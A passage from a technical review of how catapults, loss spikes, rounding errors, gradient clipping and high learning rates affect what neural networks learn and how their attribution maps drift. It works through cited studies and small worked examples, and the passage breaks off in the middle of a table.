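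The eigenvectors of this table are patterns of error across the training examples, and to a good approximation each pattern grows or shrinks independently of the others. Patterns with larger eigenvalues change faster. The largest eigenvalue also approximately determines the critical learning rate, so we can use it to predict where a spike should appear.

In their first experiments, Zhu and colleagues used gradient descent on all the data at once, with 128 photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10. They trained at learning rates of 6 and 8, above the initial critical rates of 3.6 for a fully connected network and 4.5 for a convolutional one. They then split the loss into the part in the top five eigenvectors and the part in all the others. The spike was in the first part, while the second fell almost steadily throughout. Most of what the network has learned about the training examples therefore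 survives the spike, which helps explain why the loss recovers so quickly. But the split covers only outputs on training examples, and the two-feature network shows that a map can change even when those outputs return to their earlier values.

The largest eigenvalue fell during each spike, as the curvature did in the two-weight chain. This raised the critical rate, so Zhu and colleagues could cause another catapult by increasing the learning rate again. After several catapults, the networks trained stably at rates that would have made them diverge at the start.

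In SGD, each batch has its own tangent kernel and therefore its own critical rate. To test whether this matters, Zhu and colleagues doubled the input and the desired output of one example in a synthetic dataset, which cut that example's critical rate to a quarter. They then trained on one example at a time, with a learning rate above the altered example's critical rate but below every other example's. The loss spiked only on steps that used the altered example.

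With batches of 32 photographs, they checked every step at which the training loss rose, whether slightly or in a visible spike. In 95 to 97 per cent of these steps, depending on the network, the learning rate was above the critical rate for the current batch. The share of steps above the critical rate that raised the loss could be much lower. The spikes under SGD occurred along the top eigenvector alone, and the largest eigenvalue again dropped at each one, including in a wide residual network and a small vision transformer.

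### Average input gradients after many catapults

To find out whether catapults change what a network learns, Zhu and colleagues used the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇x f(xᵢ) ∇x f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over n inputs. Each term multiplies every pair of entries in one input gradient, so the result is a square table with a row and a column for each feature. Each diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one feature, and each of the other entries shows whether the slopes for two features tend to have the same sign. The diagonal entries add up to the geometric complexity discussed earlier, but the full table also shows which features contribute to it.

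Zhu and colleagues measured the alignment between the AGOP of a trained network and that of the true function by flattening both tables into vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them. An alignment of 1 means the tables are the same apart from scale. Alignment therefore avoids a weakness of smoothness measures, which change when all the input gradients shrink by the same factor.

In one set of experiments, the inputs had 100 random features and the desired output was the product of the first two, plus a little noise. The networks trained on 2,000 examples at half the critical rate for the full dataset. At that rate, training on all the data at once should be stable, but small batches vary more and some of them have much lower critical rates. As the batches got smaller, the number of catapults rose, the test loss fell and the alignment improved:

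| Batch size | Test loss | AGOP alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (all the data) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The improvement is considerable, but even the best of these networks performed poorly. The desired output has a variance of about 1, so a network that always output zero would have a test loss of about 1. An alignment of 0.95 can also still leave most of the total squared slope on irrelevant features, because the cosine gives little weight to errors spread thinly over many features. For example, if the two relevant features have equal average squared slopes and the other 98 share the rest evenly, irrelevant features account for about 70 per cent of the total at an alignment of 0.95, compared with about 83 per cent at 0.81.

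The pattern also held on photographs of faces, house numbers and clothing, and on scanned handwritten digits. When Zhu and colleagues trained on all the data and raised the learning rate several times, both alignment and test performance improved with the number of catapults. As a control, they repeated the batch-size comparison at a twentieth of the original learning rate, where no catapults should occur, and found that batch size made little difference.

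This evidence supports a link between catapults and better average input gradients, but it is correlational. Changing the batch size also changes the noise in every update and the number of updates, and raising the learning rate affects every step that follows. The experiments compare whole training runs with more or fewer catapults, so they are closer to evidence about high learning rates than about one large update. Catapults also aren't the only way to get good alignment, since networks that started with much smaller weights had better alignment and lower test error than those that went through several catapults.

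The benefit also depends on the task. When the target output was proportional to the length of the whole input vector, so that every feature mattered, catapults improved neither alignment nor test loss. In the two-feature example above, a catapult lowers alignment from 0.99 to 0.15 if the true function depends only on the animal.

The true function is unknown for real photographs, so Zhu and colleagues used the AGOP of a strong trained network instead of the true function's AGOP. For the house numbers, that network had 97.2 per cent test accuracy. High alignment then means that the two networks respond to similar features on average, but both could rely on the same spurious feature.

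The AGOP also omits information that an attribution map can show. Multiplying the gradient by itself removes its sign, so a network and its negative have the same AGOP. Averaging removes the differences between inputs. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = |x| have the same AGOP, but for any negative input their gradients are 1 and −1. Better alignment therefore makes it more likely that a network uses the right features overall, but it doesn't show that the map for any one photograph is right.

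### Spikes under Adam

A catapult ends where the loss is flatter, but spikes can also occur where the curvature is constant. Bai and colleagues produced them by using Adam to minimise θ²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. As the gradient shrinks near a minimum, v̂, Adam's running average of squared gradients, shrinks too, which raises the effective learning rate. Adam's other running average, which smooths the gradient, raises the stability limit on this rate from 2 to 38 at the usual settings, and the spikes began when the rate reached 38.

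The gradient then starts to grow, but v̂ responds late because it still consists mostly of old, small gradients. In one run the loss began to rise at step 782, but v̂ didn't start to recover until step 845. Lowering β₂, the setting that controls how long v̂ retains old gradients, reduced the number of spikes in language models with up to 187 million weights.

The data can also cause loss spikes. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026), linear models with a squared loss spiked under both SGD and Adam when a few input directions accounted for most of the variation and the learning rate was close to the point of divergence. With small batches, that point is lower than 2 divided by the largest curvature. These models have constant curvature, so a spike can't move them to a flatter region. A loss spike alone is therefore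 not evidence of a catapult, or of the improvement in average input gradients that may accompany one.

Tian and Paquette also trained two transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both models saw the same data in the same order, so the ordinary fluctuations in their losses matched, but the spikes came at different steps. This suggests that a batch usually causes a spike only when the model's weights are vulnerable to it.

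Bai and colleagues found that spikes under Adam can end in very different ways. They trained a small transformer to find particular markers in a sequence, with 1,800 examples for training and 200 for testing, and sorted the spikes by what happened to the two losses:

| Kind of spike | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses falling | Both resume their fall |
| Benign | Training loss very low, test loss high | Test loss falls quickly |
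| Malignant | Both losses low | Training loss keeps falling, test loss levels off |
| Catastrophic | Both losses low | Neither recovers |

All four kinds of spike crossed the same stability limit, so the measure used to predict spikes can't distinguish between them in advance. The training loss recovers after both benign and malignant spikes, and only the test loss shows that the network now treats unseen examples differently. An attribution map might well change in both cases. Even a neutral spike could change a map if the test examples have the same correlations as the training data, because the test loss would not show that the network had switched from relying on the animal to relying on the grass. These categories come from one small model on one task, so they show what can happen but not how often.

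### Rounding errors

Because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, rounding can trigger a spike even when training would be stable in exact arithmetic. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that continue to train long after they fit all their training examples. Such a network scores the correct class much higher than the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, once this gap in scores exceeds about 16, the computed gradient for the correct class rounds to exactly zero, while the tiny gradients for the wrong classes stay nonzero.

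These gradients would cancel in exact arithmetic. Here they don't, so the weights of the final layer drift in a common direction, and the features feeding into it grow along with them. Eventually the gap for some example falls below the threshold, and that example's gradient suddenly returns. By then v̂ is close to zero, so Adam takes an enormous step. Liu and colleagues report that the update at a spike was typically about 50 times as large as in the previous epoch and drove the loss back to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

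This is unusually direct evidence about large updates because it includes a measurement of the update itself. In one task, division modulo 97, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy. The network's predictions on unseen examples therefore changed at about the same time as the large update, although we can't tell from accuracy which parts of the input it had begun to use.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower failure in language models. In long runs, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary can drift in the same direction. The gaps between 16-bit numbers widen as the numbers get larger, so the differences between the scores gradually become less accurate (quantization error). At high learning rates, models with 404 million weights trained normally for most of a run, but then their loss began to rise and never recovered.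 In smaller models, lower precision in the final layer made the failure happen earlier, and 32-bit precision prevented it for as long as the runs lasted.

The shared drift can also affect attribution maps before any spike. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between scores. But if that amount varies with the input, it changes the input gradient of each score. Suppose the scores for "cow" and "horse" are x₁ and 0, and drift changes them to x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. The probabilities stay the same, but the input gradient of the cow score changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The gradient of the difference between the two scores stays at (1, 0), so a map of that difference is safer for comparing checkpoints.

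### What gradient clipping changes

Many teams limit large updates by clipping the gradient. If the parameter gradient g is longer than a chosen limit c, clipping shortens it to that length without changing its direction:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

With gradients clipped to norm c, plain SGD can't take a step longer than ηc. In the two-weight example, a limit of 0.2 removes the spike. The loss stays below about 0.02, and the input gradient stays between about 0.85 and 1.2 instead of swinging from 1.63 to 0.02. But the learning rate is still above the critical rate, so the weights keep bouncing across the valley and drift towards flatter minima over several dozen steps. A run without a visible spike may therefore end with much the same change in its weights as a run with one.

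Clipping has less effect under Adam, because when a weight's gradient jumps from near zero, the weight moves by about 3η almost regardless of the size of the jump. If clipping first cuts the gradient to a tenth, m̂ and the square root of v̂ both fall to a tenth, so the step is the same.

Clipping may have no effect here, because the limit usually applies to the gradient of the whole network. One layer's gradient can grow ten-thousandfold from near zero and still be too small to push the total over the limit. Chen and colleagues clipped gradients at a norm of 1 throughout, and their models still failed. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95 works better in the example above, because v̂ responds faster and the first step after the jump is only about 0.45η.

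### Spikes that a released model never went through

*K2-V2* (2025), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models on a language model with 70 billion weights, describes how the K2 Team decided which loss spikes to undo. A program monitored the loss over a sliding window of recent steps. If the loss reached a severe peak and stayed high for the whole window, the program stopped the run and restarted it from the latest checkpoint. The team let narrow spikes pass because they usually corrected themselves, whereas wide ones had sometimes harmed performance on later tests.

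To count spikes, the team compared each loss value with the median over roughly the preceding 1 per cent of the run, and flagged values that exceeded this median by more than five times the typical fluctuation. The count covered the steps that led to the final model and the branches the team had abandoned. Most spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training, especially the first 20 per cent.

A spike in the training log may therefore not be part of the released model's history. If it lies on an abandoned branch, the large updates behind it had no direct effect on the final weights, and any change they made to the maps was discarded with the branch. Anyone studying a spike's effect on a released model would first need to check that the surviving run includes it. The spikes that remained in the K2-V2 run were mostly early and brief. About 750,000 of the 1.25 million pre-training steps came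 after the main period of instability, enough for ordinary training to change the maps again.

Chen and colleagues rolled the optimiser back to its earlier state and skipped the batches that had set off fast spikes, but new spikes appeared later. The replacement branch may therefore have large updates too.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the same team's newer models, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. The team trained all of them with Adam, using a β₂ of 0.95 and clipping gradients at a norm of 1, but the largest still had loss spikes and rollbacks. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps to make rollbacks easy, but later deleted most of them. It usually kept one every 5,000 steps, which is too far apart to isolate the effect of one update.

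For every model except the smallest, the next stage of training began from an average of several late checkpoints, so no single update produced those weights. The averaged network's map can also differ from the average of the checkpoints' maps. In the two-weight chain, (1.6, 0.625) and (0.625, 1.6) both have an input gradient of 1, but their average, (1.1125, 1.1125), has an input gradient of 1.24. Checkpoints from late in one run are usually much closer together than that, but averaging them still changes the weights in a way the loss curve doesn't show.

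## Integrated gradients in networks trained at low and high learning rates

Average input gradients can show which features a network tends to use, but people usually read attribution maps one input at a time. Barsbey and colleagues computed integrated gradients (IG) maps for individual inputs in networks trained at low and high learning rates. In most of their datasets, they knew in advance which feature was core and which was spurious.

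Barsbey and colleagues presented these experiments in October 2025. Almost all of them compare whole training runs at different learning rates. Only one small experiment follows a large update as it happens.

### Data with a known spurious feature

In each dataset, the core feature always agrees with the label, while a simpler spurious feature agrees with it for most training examples. These four datasets matter most here:

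| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Training examples that break the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones | The same for a shorter string | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | Shape of a handwritten digit | Colour of the digit | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Digit on the left | Brighter digit on the right | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object in a small photograph | Handwritten digit joined to it | 10% |

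If nearly all sevens in the training data are green, a green seven is an aligned example and a red seven is a conflicting one. In the test images, colour is unrelated to the digit, so a network that used only colour would get about 10 per cent of them right. Accuracy on such data is called unbiased accuracy.

The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to ResNets and a vision transformer. Most were trained with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, in batches of 100, until they classified every training example correctly. These included the conflicting examples, so training accuracy could not be used to tell which feature the networks relied on.

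Barsbey and colleagues used at least three random starts for most results and ten for the IG scores. They raised the learning rate until training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25 per cent for any of the starts, so training still works fairly well at the rates they call "high".

### Accuracy and attribution at different rates

Unbiased accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but the size of the increase varied widely. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, across the learning rates tested.

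| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 73–76 | 69–72 | 35.2–35.4 |
| Simple convolutional | 88–91 | 84–95 | 25–42 |
| ResNet18 | 68–92 | 85–96 | 26–48 |
| ResNet50 | 56–86 | 42–96 | 23–34 |

The learning rate made almost no difference to the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, although the rates covered only a tenfold range, compared with 250-fold for ResNet18. Even the worst ResNet18 on Colored MNIST relied heavily on shape. Colour and digit are aligned by chance in about a tenth of the test images. Even if the network got all of those right, its accuracy on the others was about 64 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for the best network.

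Barsbey and colleagues tracked the IG scores of the core, spurious and noise features during training on the parity data. Unbiased accuracy on this task ranged from 55 to 86 per cent, and a network that used only the spurious string would score 50. They show the scores at steps 0, 100, 1,500 and 3,500 for the high learning rate, and at steps up to 15,000 for the low rate. These checkpoints are much too far apart to link a change in the scores to any one update.

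Double MNIST gives the clearest comparison because the two digits occupy different pixels, so one can calculate what share of the total attribution falls on the core digit. This share rose with the learning rate, as did unbiased accuracy. A single network's share is hard to interpret because IG with a black baseline multiplies gradients by pixel brightness and so favours the brighter digit. But networks trained at different rates receive the same images, so the difference between their shares is more informative than either share alone.

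In Colored MNIST, the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. A network that recognises a green seven by its shape and one that recognises it by its colour could both have high scores along the green strokes. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that attribution is unreliable when features overlap like this. They therefore also used a class-selectivity index, which they calculate for each neuron in the last layer before the output:

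CSI = ρ × (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class (the one that activates it most), b is its average activation for all other classes, and ρ is the fraction of examples in the preferred class that activate it. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If a neuron averages 0.9 on sevens and 0.3 on other digits, and 80 per cent of sevens activate it, its CSI is 0.8 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.4. Colour is unrelated to the digit in the test data, so a neuron that responds only to colour has a CSI near zero. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, the average CSI ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across learning rates.

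### Photographs with no planted feature

Barsbey and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which are datasets of ordinary photographs. Their example maps for CIFAR highlighted backgrounds, colours and textures for networks trained at low learning rates, and the outlines of objects for networks trained at high rates.

The choice of examples may make the contrast look stronger than it is. Ten networks were trained at each rate, and the examples are test images that more than 75 per cent of the high-rate networks classified correctly and fewer than 25 per cent of the low-rate networks did. We would expect the low-rate networks to be relying on unhelpful features in such images. The maps may explain those errors, but they can't show how the two groups differ on a typical image. Images that only the low-rate networks classified correctly would be a useful comparison.

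On CIFAR, two numerical measures of the attribution maps fell as the learning rate rose. The first is the map's entropy, which is high when the scores are spread over many pixels. The second is the share of attribution that falls on the background, as identified by a separate segmentation network.

Entropy doesn't measure whether the concentrated scores are in the right place. If four pixels have 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the attribution, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, whether the 70 per cent falls on a cow or on the grass. The background share measures this more directly, but noise can raise it. Suppose a network uses only the object, which covers 40 per cent of the image. If the real scores on the object add up to 60 and noise adds another 40 spread evenly over the image, the background gets 24 per cent of the total. Halving the noise lowers the background share to 15 per cent, although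 the network still relies on the same features.

Ma and Ying found that networks trained at higher learning rates tend to have smaller input gradients, which may make their maps less noisy. Some of the drop in both map measures could therefore come from the networks computing smoother functions rather than learning better features. For ImageNet, Barsbey and colleagues reported example maps, neuron selectivity and accuracy, but neither of the two map measures. ImageNet test accuracy varied by only a point or two across learning rates.

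### Confident errors and large updates

Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate through the conflicting examples. Early in training, a network learns the spurious feature because it is simpler, so it gets aligned examples right and conflicting ones wrong. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which magnifies the network's class scores and makes it more confident, even when it is wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, heavily penalises confident errors, so the conflicting examples come to dominate the loss and the next updates push the network away from the spurious feature.

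Proposition 1 in their paper describes how this dominance grows when there are two classes. Suppose the network follows the spurious feature. On each aligned example, the score for the correct class is ahead by α, and on each conflicting example, the score for the wrong class is ahead by β. If we multiply all the scores by k, the losses on single examples are

aligned: ln(1 + e^(−αk)) ≈ e^(−αk)

conflicting: ln(1 + e^(βk)) ≈ βk

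The approximations hold when k is large. As confidence grows, the loss on an aligned example shrinks exponentially, while the loss on a conflicting example keeps rising. For a batch with n_c conflicting and n_a aligned examples, the ratio of the two total losses is approximately

(n_c / n_a) × βk × e^(αk)

The next table applies the exact losses to a batch of 98 aligned and 2 conflicting examples, with α = β = 1. The "push" columns give the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores, summed over each group. This measures how strongly each group drives the network towards or away from the spurious rule.

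| Scale k | Loss per aligned example | Loss per conflicting example | Conflicting share of batch loss | Push towards the rule | Push away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 8% | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 25% | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 82% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 99.8% | 0.03 | 2.0 |

The two pushes balance when k is about 3.9. If the network could use only the spurious feature, small steps would bring k to that value and keep it there. The learning rate could matter because a large step can overshoot that value and leave the network more confident than the data justify. The conflicting examples then dominate the next update.

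However, Proposition 1 concerns the share of the loss, which doesn't determine the size of the update. Each conflicting example can contribute a push of at most 1, so at k = 8 the total is about 2, far below the push of 26 from the aligned examples at k = 1. When conflicting examples dominate the loss, they change the direction of the update but don't necessarily make it large. A large update also requires a high learning rate or scores that respond strongly to the weights.

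Barsbey and colleagues address the second possibility in another proposition, which shows that the gradient for the spurious part of a network can grow in proportion to k while the gradient for the core part shrinks. But this result follows largely from their assumption that the network divides into separate core and spurious parts, and that the core part has already settled, which makes its gradient vanish on confidently misclassified examples.

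We can see how one update might change a map by using two weights. Let the gap between the scores be

f = cx₁ + sx₂

where x₁ is the shape and x₂ is the colour, each either 1 or −1. Suppose the network has learned c = 1 and s = 5, so it relies mostly on colour. An aligned example at (1, 1) has a gap of 6, and a conflicting example at (1, −1) has a gap of −4, which is a confident error. One step on the total loss of the same batch, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about c = 3.2 and s = 3.3.

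Because the network is linear, all three kinds of map for the input (1, 1) change from (1, 5) to (3.2, 3.3), and the share of the attribution on colour falls from 83 to 51 per cent. The maps correctly reflect the change in the network. But the core weight rises by more than the spurious weight falls, so the attribution to the core feature is far from stable.

With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves the weights only to (1.02, 4.98), but further small steps would continue in the same direction. This example therefore can't explain why networks trained at low rates keep relying on spurious features. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that a large network can memorise the few conflicting examples and keep using the spurious feature for everything else, which a network with two weights can't do.

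### Evidence for the mechanism

Across learning rates, networks with higher unbiased accuracy also had a higher peak share of loss from conflicting examples during training. Barsbey and colleagues' explanation predicts this, but the learning rate might affect both quantities separately.

Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that puts less weight on examples the network already classifies well. It raised ResNet18's unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST to as much as 91.8 per cent, close to the 92.2 per cent achieved by changing the learning rate. This supports the idea that focusing more on conflicting examples during training helps. Changing the momentum, the batch size or the penalty on large weights also brought accuracy to between 89 and 92 per cent, so good performance on this dataset is not evidence that a large update occurred.

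A high learning rate also helped under Adam, which limits how much a sudden jump in the gradient can lengthen a step. The benefit therefore probably doesn't depend on unusually large gradients. The conflicting examples could still matter by changing the direction of the updates, which fits the calculation above.

In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1 and reduced the rate to 0.001 at different times. Networks that kept the high rate for about 1,000 steps got nearly all of its benefit. A high rate therefore has its effect early in this setting, so we can infer little from this result about a loss spike late in training.

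### A large update to one neuron

Barsbey and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of one large update in a plot of 50 training steps. The plot tracks one neuron in a fully connected network trained on Colored MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1. One line shows the size of the neuron's parameter gradient, and the other shows an attribution-based estimate of how much the neuron relies on the spurious feature. The estimate rises until a large gradient occurs, then drops. Barsbey and colleagues call this a "reset" and compare it to a catapult.

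With plain SGD at a fixed learning rate, a large gradient means a large update, so the plot does show one. The timing makes it plausible that the update reduced the neuron's reliance on colour. But the estimate stays between roughly 0.5 and 0.7, so the fall may be too modest to call a "reset".

It is also unclear how well the estimate measures reliance on colour, because colour and shape share the same pixels in this dataset. The network also has no biases, so by Hesse and colleagues' result, IG with a zero baseline doesn't damp the effect of a ReLU unit switching on or off.

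A change in one neuron might not alter the attribution map for the network's output, because another neuron could become more sensitive to colour at the same step, or the next layer could give more weight to the remaining colour information. Testing this would require maps for the output from immediately before and after the update.

Barsbey and colleagues say that conflicting examples "presumably" caused the large gradient. One could test this by returning to the checkpoint before the update and repeating the step without the conflicting examples. If the drop disappeared, those examples would be the likely cause. Replacing them with aligned examples would keep the batch the same size. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with a single altered example.

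A second experiment covers many more neurons but doesn't isolate the effect of any single update. Barsbey and colleagues measured how selective each neuron in ResNet18's last layer was for the digit and for its colour, again on Colored MNIST. At the high learning rate, nearly all the neurons that were more selective for the digit after about step 10 remained so at the end of training. Neurons that were more selective for colour were much less likely to stay that way. This would happen if large updates repeatedly disrupted the colour neurons, but also if those neurons changed gradually.

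### How independent are the checks on IG?

Barsbey and colleagues use integrated gradients (IG) to measure how networks change, so they must assume that IG is about equally reliable at low and high learning rates. If IG were noisier at low rates, for example, the maps could differ even if the networks used the same features. They compare IG with three other measures, which depend on the same assumptions to varying degrees.

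DeepLift, another attribution method, compares each unit's activation on the input with its activation on a baseline, then passes the differences back to the input features. For CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues found that DeepLift maps led to the same conclusions as IG maps. But in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a linear output, the standard version of DeepLift gives the same scores as IG for the same baseline, because both use each unit's average slope between the baseline and the input. The two methods can differ in deeper networks such as ResNet18, so their agreement there is some evidence that the result isn't peculiar to IG, although an error caused by their shared baseline could still affect both.

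Class selectivity is more independent of IG because it uses activations and labels, not gradients or a baseline. On Double MNIST, selectivity and the share of IG on the core digit followed similar patterns across learning rates in five kinds of network. However, selectivity measures what the last hidden layer represents, and the output may not use all of it. A network could have neurons that respond to the left digit even though its output depends mainly on the right one.

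The agreement is also between trends, and any two quantities that rise with the learning rate will appear to agree when compared across learning rates. The agreement would be more convincing if, among networks trained at the same rate, those with higher selectivity also had more attribution on the core digit.

Unbiased accuracy, the strongest of the three checks, doesn't depend on attribution. If a network classifies conflicting test images correctly, it can't be relying only on the spurious feature, whatever its map shows. On Double MNIST, this check supports the same conclusion as IG. But accuracy also depends on how well a network has learned the core feature. A network that ignored colour would still score badly if it couldn't recognise shapes, so a rise in accuracy need not mean less reliance on colour.

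Accuracy also can't show that the map for any one image is correct. Together, the checks make it likely that high-rate networks rely more on the core digit in Double MNIST, and that IG detects the difference on average. The evidence is weaker for ordinary photographs, where the core feature is unknown. A direct check would be to change a feature whose effect is known and see whether the map changes.

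### Replications and rival explanations

Other researchers have also found that higher learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features. *The Silent Helper* reports that higher rates and smaller batches improved accuracy on the group a network handled worst, by more than the general improvement in accuracy could explain. But the benefit probably shrinks once the rate is too high. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, networks learned a small set of features relevant to the task when the initial rate was in a middle range, but not when it was lower or higher. Barsbey and colleagues stopped raising the rate before accuracy fell too far, so they would have missed most of any such decline.

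The main disagreement is about why the learning rate matters. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) attributes the benefit to an effect of SGD that gets stronger with higher learning rates and smaller batches. The idea builds on work such as *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021), which proved that SGD carries an implicit penalty, like the one Dherin and colleagues used, on the gradients of individual batches. For small batches, the penalty's strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

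This penalty acts through many ordinary steps and doesn't need an occasional large one. Mirzaie and colleagues also found that gradient descent on all the data at once gave no such benefit and could even increase reliance on spurious features. This result is hard to explain with Proposition 1 alone, because the ratio of losses depends on the proportion of conflicting examples, which is the same in the full dataset as in an average batch.

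The two explanations may be partly compatible. If 2.5 per cent of examples are conflicting, a random batch of 10 has none of them about 78 per cent of the time. When a batch contains one, conflicting examples make up a tenth of it, four times their share of the full dataset. Small batches therefore produce occasional updates in which conflicting examples have unusual influence. An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed and giving every batch the same proportion of conflicting examples.

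Another explanation involves the margin, how far the correct class's score is ahead of the others, relative to the size of the weights. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* argues that training favours networks with a large margin, and that this can lead them to rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature alone fits every example. High learning rates might then reduce this reliance by making the margins more even.

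If that were the reason, the losses on aligned and conflicting examples should be closer at high rates, but Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST. On Double MNIST, the average aligned loss was 0.0095 times the average conflicting loss at the low rate and 0.0000074 times at the high rate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) casts further doubt on the margin explanation by showing that a preference for spurious features can remain when the margin is controlled.

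Lim and colleagues instead link these features to the largest eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, mainly in linear networks. Zhu and colleagues found that loss spikes during catapults were concentrated in the same part of the kernel. If both findings hold in the same network, a catapult would disturb the spurious feature more than the core one. This would help explain the "reset", but the findings come from different settings, so the explanation would need its own experiment.

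A network can keep relying on a spurious feature even when some training examples conflict with it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained with small learning rates and large batches. The label depended on whether two inputs differed, and a third, spurious input agreed with the label on most examples. They proved that when conflicting examples are rare enough, the network learns the spurious feature first, and the growth of that feature suppresses the core one. Accuracy approaches 100 per cent on aligned examples and zero on conflicting ones.

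When conflicting examples were more common, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learned the core feature too. It learned this feature in a separate set of neurons and kept the ones that used the spurious input. This resembles Barsbey and colleagues' account of training at a low learning rate, in which no update is disruptive enough to remove the spurious part.

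## How far maps move between checkpoints of one training run

Checkpoints from a single run are easier to compare than networks trained at different learning rates, because they share all their training up to the earlier checkpoint. Several studies have measured how far attribution maps move between such checkpoints, which are usually at least an epoch (one pass through the training data) apart. All of these studies cover ordinary training or fine-tuning, and none isolates a large update. They still show how to measure the movement and how easily the measurement can mislead.

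### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Researchers usually average attribution drift over a fixed set of inputs, the probe set. They need to normalise the scores first, since a network whose outputs double will have scores twice as large. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Sahil Dhayalkar takes the absolute value of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores for each input add up to 1. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so if a word counts for a positive review at one checkpoint and equally strongly against it at the next, the normalised map stays the same.

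The next choice is how to compare two normalised maps. Dhayalkar uses Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the features. Another option is overlap: keep the features that score above some threshold in each map, then divide the number kept in both maps by the number kept in either. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to compare photographs, combines the averages, the spread and the pattern of two maps:

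SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores in the two maps, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that stabilise the division.

Suppose a map has four features, and compare the effects of two possible updates:

| | Animal | Grass | Fence | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
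| After update A | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| After update B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Update A moves almost half of the attribution onto the animal. Update B only swaps two minor features. For overlap and SSIM, we can rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, with an overlap threshold of 0.2 and SSIM constants of 0.01 and 0.03. The similarities to the earlier map are then:

| Measure | Update A | Update B |
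|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Overlap | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SSIM | 0.80 | 0.99 |

By rank correlation, update A changed nothing and update B caused all the drift. By overlap, update B changed nothing, and SSIM nearly agrees.

Rank correlation is especially misleading in long texts, where most words score close to zero and tiny changes can reorder them. If the top two of ten words keep their places and the other eight shuffle at random, the average drift is about 0.51, even though the two most important words have not moved. Overlap is not affected by such shuffling, but it depends on the threshold, and a feature that slips from just above it to just below counts as completely lost.

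### A stabilisation point fixed by its definition

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on each of two tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive and judging whether a sentence answered a question. After each epoch, he computed gradient-times-input maps for the same 500 validation examples, using three random seeds for each combination of model and task.

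Dhayalkar summarised each run by its "reasoning stabilization point", which is meant to be the earliest epoch after which drift stays low. It came at epoch 3 in every run. In the ordinary runs, average accuracy at that point was within about one percentage point of its peak. He concludes that the evidence a model relies on settles early, by the time accuracy levels off or before.

However, the definition almost guarantees that the stabilisation point will be epoch 3. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅, where D₂ is the drift between epochs 1 and 2. The threshold for "low" drift is the median of these four values. The stabilisation point is the first epoch whose drift, averaged with the next epoch's, is no higher than this threshold.

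Suppose drift falls steadily. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average starting at epoch 2 is (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is higher than the median because D₂ is higher than D₄. The average starting at epoch 3 is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which is exactly the median. The stabilisation point is therefore epoch 3, however much or little the drift falls:

| Drift at epochs 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Threshold | Stabilisation point |
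|---|---|---|
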